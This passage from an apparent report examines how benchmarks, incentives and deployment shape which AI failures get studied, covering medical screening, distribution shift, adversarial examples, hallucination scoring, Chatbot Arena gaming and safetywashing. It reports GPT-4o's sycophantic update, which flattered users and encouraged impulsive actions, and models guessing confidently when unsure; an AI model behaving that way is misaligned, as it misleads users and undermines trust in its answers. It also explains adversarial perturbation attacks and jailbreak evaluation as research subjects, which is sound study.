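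Google's researchers changed the procedure during the study to have eye specialists look at the rejected images and the patients' records before deciding whether a visit was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The program later performed well on the patients it could assess. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The program detected 91.4% of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images, and gave about as many false alarms as they did.

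In India, clinics have used the program to screen more than 600,000 people. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues had eye doctors grade a sample of 4,537 photographs. Among patients whose images the program accepted, it referred everyone with severe disease to a doctor. There were only about 146 such patients, so by the rule of three the true miss rate could still be as high as 2%.

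The program still rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while the doctors considered only 13.1% too poor to grade. For patients over 60, it rejected almost a third. Brant and colleagues acknowledge that rejections are expensive for patients and health systems, and say that Google set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis. The model would predict a high threshold if misses hurt the company more than rejections do. The threshold may also be medically sound, since half of untreated eyes with the most severe form of the disease go blind within five years.

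Google has since licensed the program to partners in India and Thailand. *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (Jackie Wang, 2025) announced a plan for about a million free screenings in Thailand over ten years, and Google's combined target for the two countries is six million. Few companies have published comparable evidence. Brant and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google or its sister company Verily, knew of no earlier large study of an approved eye-screening program after its release. They describe such monitoring as costly.

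### Who pays and who can see

Both medical products performed worse in some hospitals or clinics than their developers' figures suggested, but Google's errors were easier to notice than Epic's. A nurse in Thailand knew within minutes that Google's program had rejected a photograph, and the patient was there to complain. A hospital using Epic's program could miss cases of sepsis for years without knowing that the software had failed. Google also needed nurses and health officials to want its product, while the hospital had already bought Epic's record system.

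A company therefore has good reason to study even a very rare failure if it expects to bear the consequences and outsiders can trace the failure to its product. If the consequences fall on other people, or nobody can tell that the product was responsible, improving average performance is usually the better investment. Outside researchers can change this by making a failure visible, but they need records like the ones Michigan had for its own patients.

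## What became of research on unfamiliar and hostile inputs?

Researchers at universities and companies have written thousands of papers on failures outside the usual test set. Some concern unfamiliar data, such as photographs from a new source, and others hostile inputs designed to cause errors. This work showed that high test scores are less reassuring than they look, but most of it went on to use its own datasets, averages and rankings.

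### A second ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made the new ImageNet test set mentioned earlier to check whether years of tuning had inflated the scores (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They collected Flickr photographs from about the same years as the originals, had Mechanical Turk workers check the labels under the original instructions, and chose 10,000 images. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% on the original test set to 72% on the new one, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44%.

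The gap between a model's error rates on the old test set S and the new one S′ has three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

D and D′ are the populations of images from which the two sets were drawn. The first part grows if researchers have tuned their models to the old images. The second comes from differences between the two populations. The third comes from chance in sampling the new images, and accounts for only about one percentage point with a set of 10,000.

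If tuning were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. In fact they lost slightly less. Across all the models, the accuracies in percent roughly followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored ten points higher on the old test scored about eleven points higher on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could almost restore the original scores by using only the easiest candidates. They had tried to avoid any difference in difficulty, yet this small one lowered the models' accuracy by about as much as five years of progress had raised it.

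### Blur, snow and other hospitals

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by adding computer-generated damage such as noise, blur, pixelation or snow to ImageNet's own test photographs, at five strengths. Newer networks called ResNets were more accurate than AlexNet on clean images, but after adjusting for that, they handled the damage hardly any better. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects.

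In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) then assembled ten datasets of shifts that occur in practice, such as test data from a hospital or wildlife camera that is absent from the training data. Models did much worse on the new sources than on familiar ones, and existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the gap. Most of the 23 researchers worked at universities, but some worked at Microsoft and the drug-discovery company Recursion.

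Image models later became much better at some of these tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared more than 200 of them and called a model robust if it was at least 75% accurate on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy on shifted data. Three models, OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN and BASIC, passed on natural shifts, such as sketches or bad weather. All three were trained on at least 400 million images paired with text. No model passed on artificially damaged images like those in ImageNet-C, although the two Google models had no published results on that test.

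Companies reduced a failure that academics had studied for years, and they did so largely by training bigger models on more varied data. They also kept many training details private, which made it hard for outsiders to tell what had helped.

The size of the improvement depends on the measure. CLIP was 75.5% accurate on ImageNet and kept 94% of that accuracy on the shifted images, so it would get about 71% of them right. A conventional network with 88.3% accuracy on ImageNet kept only 81% of it and failed the robustness test, but it would also get about 71% of the shifted images right.

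A classifier trained only on dogs and cats should still recognise a dog in a raincoat, but it should not assign either label to a fox. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call the first case covariate shift, because the inputs change but their correct labels do not, and the second semantic shift. A deployed system has to handle both, and they report that there is still no settled best practice for detecting shifts in complex real-world data. ImageNet-C tests only covariate shift, since every image in it has a correct label from the original list.

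### Fifty models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, most of them Google employees, found that models with nearly identical scores on an ordinary test can differ much more on unfamiliar inputs, a problem the ordinary test can't reveal. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), they trained 50 copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting values of the weights. On the usual test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images.

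Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a misleading clue in the data. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, for instance, and one program learned to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. Relying on the ink raises accuracy on test images from the same clinics, so a model with this flaw scores higher than one without it. With underspecification, many different models, both sound and flawed, fit the data and score equally well on the test, and training settles on one of them more or less by chance.

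D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in models meant for practical use. They trained ten copies of a program to detect diabetic eye disease, the task Google had tried to automate in Thailand. The copies' performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Among ten copies of a skin-condition classifier, accuracy varied more for one darker skin type than chance would easily explain, though they called this result exploratory. Copies of the language model BERT, trained to judge whether two sentences meant similar things, did about equally well at that task, but the correlation between their judgments about occupations and the share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

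Google's researchers published a warning that applied to the company's own products, which fits the view that deployment can draw research towards hidden failures. They proposed testing each required behaviour separately, for example on every type of camera a clinic might use. The results apply only to the copy tested, so a company that retrains its model has to run the tests again. Using a larger network didn't remove the problem. Its copies varied by 0.1 points on ImageNet but by 1.9 on images with altered contrast.

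### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify a photograph it had got right. Such altered photographs are the best-known adversarial examples. In the standard version of the problem, the attacker starts with a test image x whose correct label is y and looks for the most damaging small change δ:

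δ* = the δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here L is the loss on a single image, f is the model, and i runs over the numbers that make up the image. A common limit is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change each brightness value by up to eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers then report how often the altered images fool the model:

robust error = Pr[f(x + δ*) ≠ y]

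Arithmetic shows why such small changes can matter. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight of either w or −w and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every number by ε in the harmful direction changes the total by 150,000 × εw. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically change the total by √150,000 × εw, or about 390 × εw. The attack therefore changes the total nearly 400 times as much as noise that looks much the same, so a tester who tried random noise would almost never find it.

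Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but an attacker with access to a network can compute the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each input number would affect the loss. The usual attacks follow the gradient for one or more steps.

### Do real attackers do this?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a product whose attackers would need to make changes that people couldn't notice, and found none. Four of the five researchers worked at Google. In one of their examples, a pirate streaming a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but can crop the picture heavily because viewers will put up with it. Anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They also thought ordinary forgery might work better than an attack other researchers had imagined,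 in which a criminal alters a check so that a bank's network reads a larger amount. They reasoned that a teller who compared that amount with the check would see the mismatch, and the bank would reverse the payment.

An attacker could also submit unaltered images until the system got one wrong. Many defences against tiny changes made models less accurate on unaltered images, which helps this attacker. If a defence raised the error rate on those images from 5% to 12.5%, the attacker would need eight attempts on average instead of 20.

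Gilmer and colleagues also tried a less restricted attack on the best defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it under the standard rules. They changed only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, and the defence failed completely. Another attack, which drew a random line across the image, needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They found no adversarial examples in a public database of AI incidents. A security company also gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that had left its phishing detector unsure whether they were fake sites built to steal passwords. Most were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers looked closely at some of the rest, they found tricks that were decades old.

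This evidence has gaps. An attack that nobody noticed would not be in the incident database, and a page that fooled the detector completely would not be among its low-confidence results. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove the claim in their title. They have better evidence that researchers overlooked attackers' costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about adversarial machine learning, and only three of those gave a cost in money.

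Later work largely agrees. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often study a model by itself, though in practice it is one part of a larger system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient attacks as impractical against software that detects network intruders, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients.

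Customer demand therefore doesn't explain this literature well. In the talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021), a Microsoft researcher, counted more than 2,300 papers in six years. Yet almost 90% of the organisations in a recent survey said they were not equipped to protect their models. Those organisations may have been careless, or may have had more urgent threats to deal with. A more likely reason for so many papers is that the problem had clear rules and a score that anyone with a standard dataset could compute. That may also help explain why companies published relatively more than universities on adversarial examples, since company researchers compete with academics for places at the same conferences.

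### The case for a toy problem

Ian Goodfellow, who helped write the 2018 critique, had also helped define the standard problem. He and his co-authors meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped a solution would carry over to harder problems. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a scientific reason to study it: a model that outperforms people can do no better than guessing after tiny changes to its inputs, so robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy misses.

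The toy problem did let researchers check one another's claims. By 2018, three papers had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Defences usually look stronger than they are because they were tested with a weak attack, one that misses the most damaging change, δ*. Finding that worst case is computationally intractable in general. Goodfellow had hoped that defences would carry over to other kinds of change, but the best ones, which worked by training directly against the standard attack, did not.

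Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reassessed the field after a decade of this work. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, had helped to break many of the 18 defences. They say the toy problem remains largely unsolved and that its successors for language models are harder in three ways:

- **Defining success:** Everyone can agree that a cat is not a dog, but whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of opinion. A model that repeats a dangerous text after the user has typed it in full has technically produced harmful content, but has revealed nothing.
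- **Finding the worst case:** An attacker can type anything, so there is no limit like ε. People still find better attacks than automatic methods do.
- **Checking the result:** Researchers often use another language model as the judge, which makes mistakes of its own. Companies also update their models without notice, so others can't repeat a test.

Hostile inputs are a practical problem for chatbots because anyone can send them a message. Apruzzese and colleagues still seem to have been right about how attackers work, since the most effective ones rely more on ingenuity than on gradients.

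Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers return to small, precisely defined problems when they seek scientific understanding, and show a clear and immediate harm when they write about real security. They acknowledge the opposing view that the field is struggling because it has finally taken on realistic problems. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, but see little improvement in the worst case.

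### What reviewers reward

Researchers need publications, and busy reviewers can easily recognise a higher score as progress, whether it measures a model's accuracy or the strength of an attack. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observed in *AttackBench* that researchers kept reporting that their new attacks beat earlier ones, but under different conditions each time. To address this, Cinà and colleagues built a benchmark that compares the attacks under the same conditions.

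A striking attack may also be easier to publish than a good defence. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, explains that an attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 review articles on AI security and privacy and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further set of surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1 across the 15 for which Zhang could calculate it.

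The size of the imbalance depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review of attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, while one review of defences cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Counting duplicates, the ratio of attack to defence papers across all 16 reviews is 1.4 to 1. It drops to 1.1 without the first of these two reviews and rises to 1.9 without the second.

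Zhang's figures also differ by field. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 189 to 90 at security venues, but only by 332 to 297 at AI venues, and three of the largest AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) had more papers on defences. Security reviewers may prefer attack papers, or researchers may submit more of them to security venues. We can't tell which from published papers alone, because nobody has counted the rejected ones. The sample also misses defences that companies use but never publish.

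Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that judging papers by benchmark results discourages ideas whose value appears only later. The LSTM, a network for handling sequences, came out in 1997 and attracted little notice for years before it powered voice assistants. Neural translation methods also existed in 1997, but older statistical methods scored better until more data and computing power became available. In 2014 a reviewer doubted whether the paper that introduced generative adversarial networks was strong enough for a leading conference.

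But that conference accepted the paper, and the other two ideas also eventually succeeded. These examples are therefore better evidence that benchmarks delay ideas than that they stop them permanently. Lotfi and colleagues admit that examples of abandoned ideas would be hard to find. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential.

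Lotfi and colleagues worry most about safety research. People have to decide together what counts as safe, whereas whether a photograph shows a bird is a matter of fact. An early safety benchmark may therefore fix a definition before people have agreed on one. Research on adversarial examples suggests how this can happen. The researchers who started it chose a limit on pixel changes for convenience, and dozens of later papers treated robustness within that limit as if it were security. Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark performance, and accept the best of each.

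### A new test, but the same kind of score

Robustness researchers changed the test inputs much more than they changed the scoring. ImageNet-C has 15 main kinds of damage, and a model's overall score is its mean corruption error:

mCE = (1/15) Σ (model's error on damage c ÷ AlexNet's error on damage c)

Four of the 15 kinds of image corruption are blurs and one is snow, so blur counts four times as much as snow. That weighting might suit a phone camera, but not a car that has to drive in snow. The standard adversarial score uses the worst change found for each image but averages the results over all images, so misclassifying a stop sign counts no more than misclassifying a dog.

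WILDS departs further from this habit. It ranks models on satellite images by their accuracy in the worst region of the world, and on product reviews by their accuracy for a reviewer near the bottom when reviewers are ranked by accuracy. If a model fails in Africa, it can't make up for that by improving in Europe. But WILDS still relies on groups chosen in advance, and it counts all errors equally, whatever their consequences.

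Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison that is closer to the decision a company faces. If a share a of a system's inputs are attacks, its overall error rate is:

(1 − a) × error on normal inputs + a × error under attack

In that comparison, a defended image classifier was better than an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of its inputs. That share differs from product to product, so a benchmark can't supply it, but the company that runs a product can try to estimate it from its logs.

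## How do the scores used for language models decide which failures count?

Developers compare language models using exam-style benchmarks, public votes and tests on their own customers. Academics designed some of these measures and companies designed others, but all of them can rate a harmful answer as highly as a harmless one, or higher.

### Why guessing pays

Most exam-style benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is one reason models still make things up. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

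Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.2. Even a guess with a 1% chance has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a developer who wants the highest score should have the model answer every question.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. If the guess is right with probability p, its expected score is p − L(1 − p). With a one-point penalty, the 20% guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the model does better to decline. Answering pays only when:

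p − L(1 − p) > 0

p(1 + L) > L

p > L/(1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence when a wrong answer loses 1 point, above 75% when it loses 3, and above 90% when it loses 9. This is Chow's rule for the reject option, the choice not to answer, with exam marks in place of losses.

Hallucination comes from the first stage of training as well as from scoring. In that stage, a model learns to predict text, and it can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues show, under simplified assumptions, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to decline to answer, but developers who choose between models by accuracy have a reason to limit how often it does.

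*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from OpenAI's own models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

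The researchers also tested a simple remedy on four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. The researchers then stated the marking rules in each question, and the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. When there was no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

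*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that better scoring can't cure hallucination, because a model can't detect when it lacks the facts. The experiment is evidence against the strong form of this claim, since the models declined to answer more often when the stated penalty was higher. But they were still badly overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so declining every question would have scored higher.

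Blaming other people's benchmarks is convenient for a company, which could choose its models by a different score. OpenAI sometimes accepts slightly lower accuracy, as it did with GPT-5-mini. But a company that does this alone may look worse than its competitors in every published comparison.

Right-or-wrong marking also groups together failures that need different fixes. For *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), Yang and Hou gave mathematics questions to three models from Alibaba's Qwen series and two from DeepSeek. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 Qwen responses ran out of space before reaching a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 from DeepSeek. Accuracy counts these as wrong answers, although a higher limit may be enough to fix them. When the researchers quadrupled the limit, no DeepSeek responses ran out of space.

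### Have benchmarks changed their marking?

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions an honest refusal could still score lower than an answer containing invented facts.

The established benchmarks seem not to have changed how they score answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that MMLU and three other well-known benchmarks still gave no credit for declining to answer. One of these, the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, is also used to train models. A model that declines a GSM8K problem during training gets no credit, so the scoring directly shapes its behaviour.

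New tests have brought more change. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience*, citing Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. At launch, the company reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

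Results from October 2026, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, show how much the marking can matter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The published scores imply roughly the following:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | 10% | 37% |
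| Net score (penalty of 1) | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 45 |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered one question in twenty incorrectly and gave no full answer to more than a third. That would be hard for a model without at least a rough ability to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a prominent overall ranking, now also uses this kind of marking. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. With those weights, Gemini 4 Carbon would earn about 10.3 of the 15 available points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4, although Fable is more accurate.

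Researchers disagree about whether to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state it, because the right level of caution depends on the use. For example, an invented acronym does less damage than an invented weight limit for a lift. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducted four points for each wrong answer, so answering was worthwhile only at 80% confidence or higher, but it did not disclose this penalty to the products. It therefore measured how cautious they are by default. Users rarely say how much harm a mistake would do, so a model could adjust well to a stated penalty and still guess when unsure in ordinary use.

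### Votes between two answers

Exam-style marking doesn't suit requests that have no single correct answer, such as a poem or advice about a job. Chatbot Arena, a website that began as an academic project in 2023, leaves the judgment to the public. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ:

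Pr(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the site's scale, a model that is 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Rankings based on users' votes can penalize only the errors that voters notice. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that these rankings measure how persuasive a model is to typical users with typical requests. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells human evaluation of AI, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer included a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*.

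Even when voters notice a dangerous answer, the score hardly changes. If 10 of a model's 10,000 votes concern medical emergencies, and the model loses all ten but wins half of the rest, its score falls by about a third of a point.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies can also raise their scores without building a better model. They studied records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared unusually rarely.

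"The Leaderboard Illusion," a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested ten in early 2025. The study found no private tests by universities.

The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if the scores come from identical versions of a model. Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If a company entered 27 identical versions with that margin, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

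LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly said that the two scores were within the margin of error, but a company exploits such random differences when it picks the best score. LMArena's better argument is that votes keep arriving after a release, so the advantage shrinks. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

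Singh and colleagues had estimated a much larger gain from a simulation. One passage gives about 100 points for ten versions, but another gives about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena pointed out that the size of the gain depended on how much variation the researchers had put into the simulation. LMArena's figure is therefore the better guide to the effect of chance alone. Real versions also differ in style and quality, and a company can learn from private tests which style voters like.

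The two sides also disagreed about access to data, but less than it seemed. LMArena objected to a figure of about 9% for open models and put it at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had applied the 9% only to models whose developers release everything needed to reproduce them. They reported another 29.7% for models with public weights, for a total of 38.6%. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

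To see what a company could do with that data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of training data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, using another AI model as the judge.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
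| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The extra data more than doubled the model's win rate but didn't improve its general knowledge. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters. ArenaHard scores closely match the public ranking across existing models, but a model tuned this way might not gain as much with real voters.

LMArena said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies didn't address the main issue, that companies could pick their best result and hide the others. LMArena later said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. It also promised to show which models it had retired.

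### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A company with millions of users can measure their preferences with an A/B test, which gives a new version of a product to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 before updating GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

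OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about tone and style, and none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process didn't include a sycophancy test or the work some of its researchers were doing on emotional reliance on chatbots. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than a few testers' impressions and released the new version.

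The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to delaying a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B tests looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

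People disagree about whether commercial pressure was to blame. The AI Disclosures Project, the group behind Strauss and colleagues' count of AI papers, argues in *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) that competition for market share led OpenAI to release the update despite conflicting test results. The same post quotes Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, who saw the release as an honest technical mistake by a company that cares more about being useful than about keeping people hooked.

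OpenAI's account is compatible with both views. The chatbot could have become flattering without anyone at the company wanting it to, because a thumbs-up records what a user likes at that moment, and a short test wouldn't show the effects of months of flattery. OpenAI also withdrew a version that its test users had liked, which a company interested only in approval ratings would have had little reason to do. But it acted after the problem had become obvious in public use.

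### Safety scores that follow general ability

Even a benchmark intended to measure safety may mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked for this in three steps:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as MMLU.
2. They combined the results into one ability score, choosing the weights so that the score captured as much of the difference between models as possible. It captured 71%.
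3. They ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse.

In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models got safer scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
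| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Pleasing voters | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy test | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A company could raise its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, which it would probably do anyway, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. But a year before the GPT-4o update, they found that sycophancy was worse in more capable models.

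A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since users benefit if larger models repeat fewer misconceptions. But its score gives a company little reason to pay for research aimed at safety in particular. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The correlations may also have changed since 2024, because companies now train their models differently.

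The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, which it needs for deciding when to decline. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Suppose model A is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while model B is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time:

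A: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

B: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

Both are perfectly calibrated, but B looks far worse because it gets fewer answers right. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, compared with 20.1% between accuracy and a measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy. A developer who compared models by Brier score could therefore mistake higher accuracy for better decisions about when to answer.

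Criticism of benchmarks has grown along with their use. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 110 critical studies from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them published in 2023 or later. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poorly documented data, scores that don't measure what their names suggest, and developers who game the results. They concluded that commercial competition often puts record scores ahead of wider social concerns.

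The researchers, who worked for the European Commission, started from one well-known critique and followed citations to others. They excluded most papers that introduced or used a benchmark, so the review is a good guide to what can go wrong but not to how often. The review includes an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark.

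### Tests in which one error can cancel the credit

Some newer tests come closer to how a customer would judge the work. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark with Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. A model produces legal documents, which three judges check against a list of requirements. Since version 1.1, a document that meets every requirement but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. AutomationBench-AA measures how many objectives AI agents complete in simulated business software without breaking the rules.

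Artificial Analysis has a test of how models communicate that covers 30 personality traits, and it runs OpenAI's HealthBench, which grades 5,000 health conversations by criteria that doctors wrote. But many of its other tests cover work that businesses would pay for, such as coding, banking support and data analysis. A law firm that files a document with an invented case suffers much of the harm itself, so it has good reason to ask for a test that catches the error.

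These tests penalize an error within a task much more heavily, but most still average the results over all tasks, regardless of how much an error in each would cost the client.

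## Which failures do language-model companies study, and which do they leave?

Language-model companies publish mostly on how to train a model to behave well and how to examine it before release, and much less on what happens once people use it. Universities show a similar pattern. The evidence comes mainly from three counts of papers, each with its own definition of safety.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published

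Delaney and colleagues looked for technical research that could make large-scale accidents or misuse of AI less likely. They drew up 11 categories from earlier research agendas, then collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on one of the three companies' websites or its first author worked for one of them. They read titles and abstracts, assigned each paper to one category and used a language model to check their choices. They ended up with 80 papers.

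| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Human feedback: better ways to train models on people's judgments | 31 |
| Interpretability: working out what goes on inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness: acceptable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
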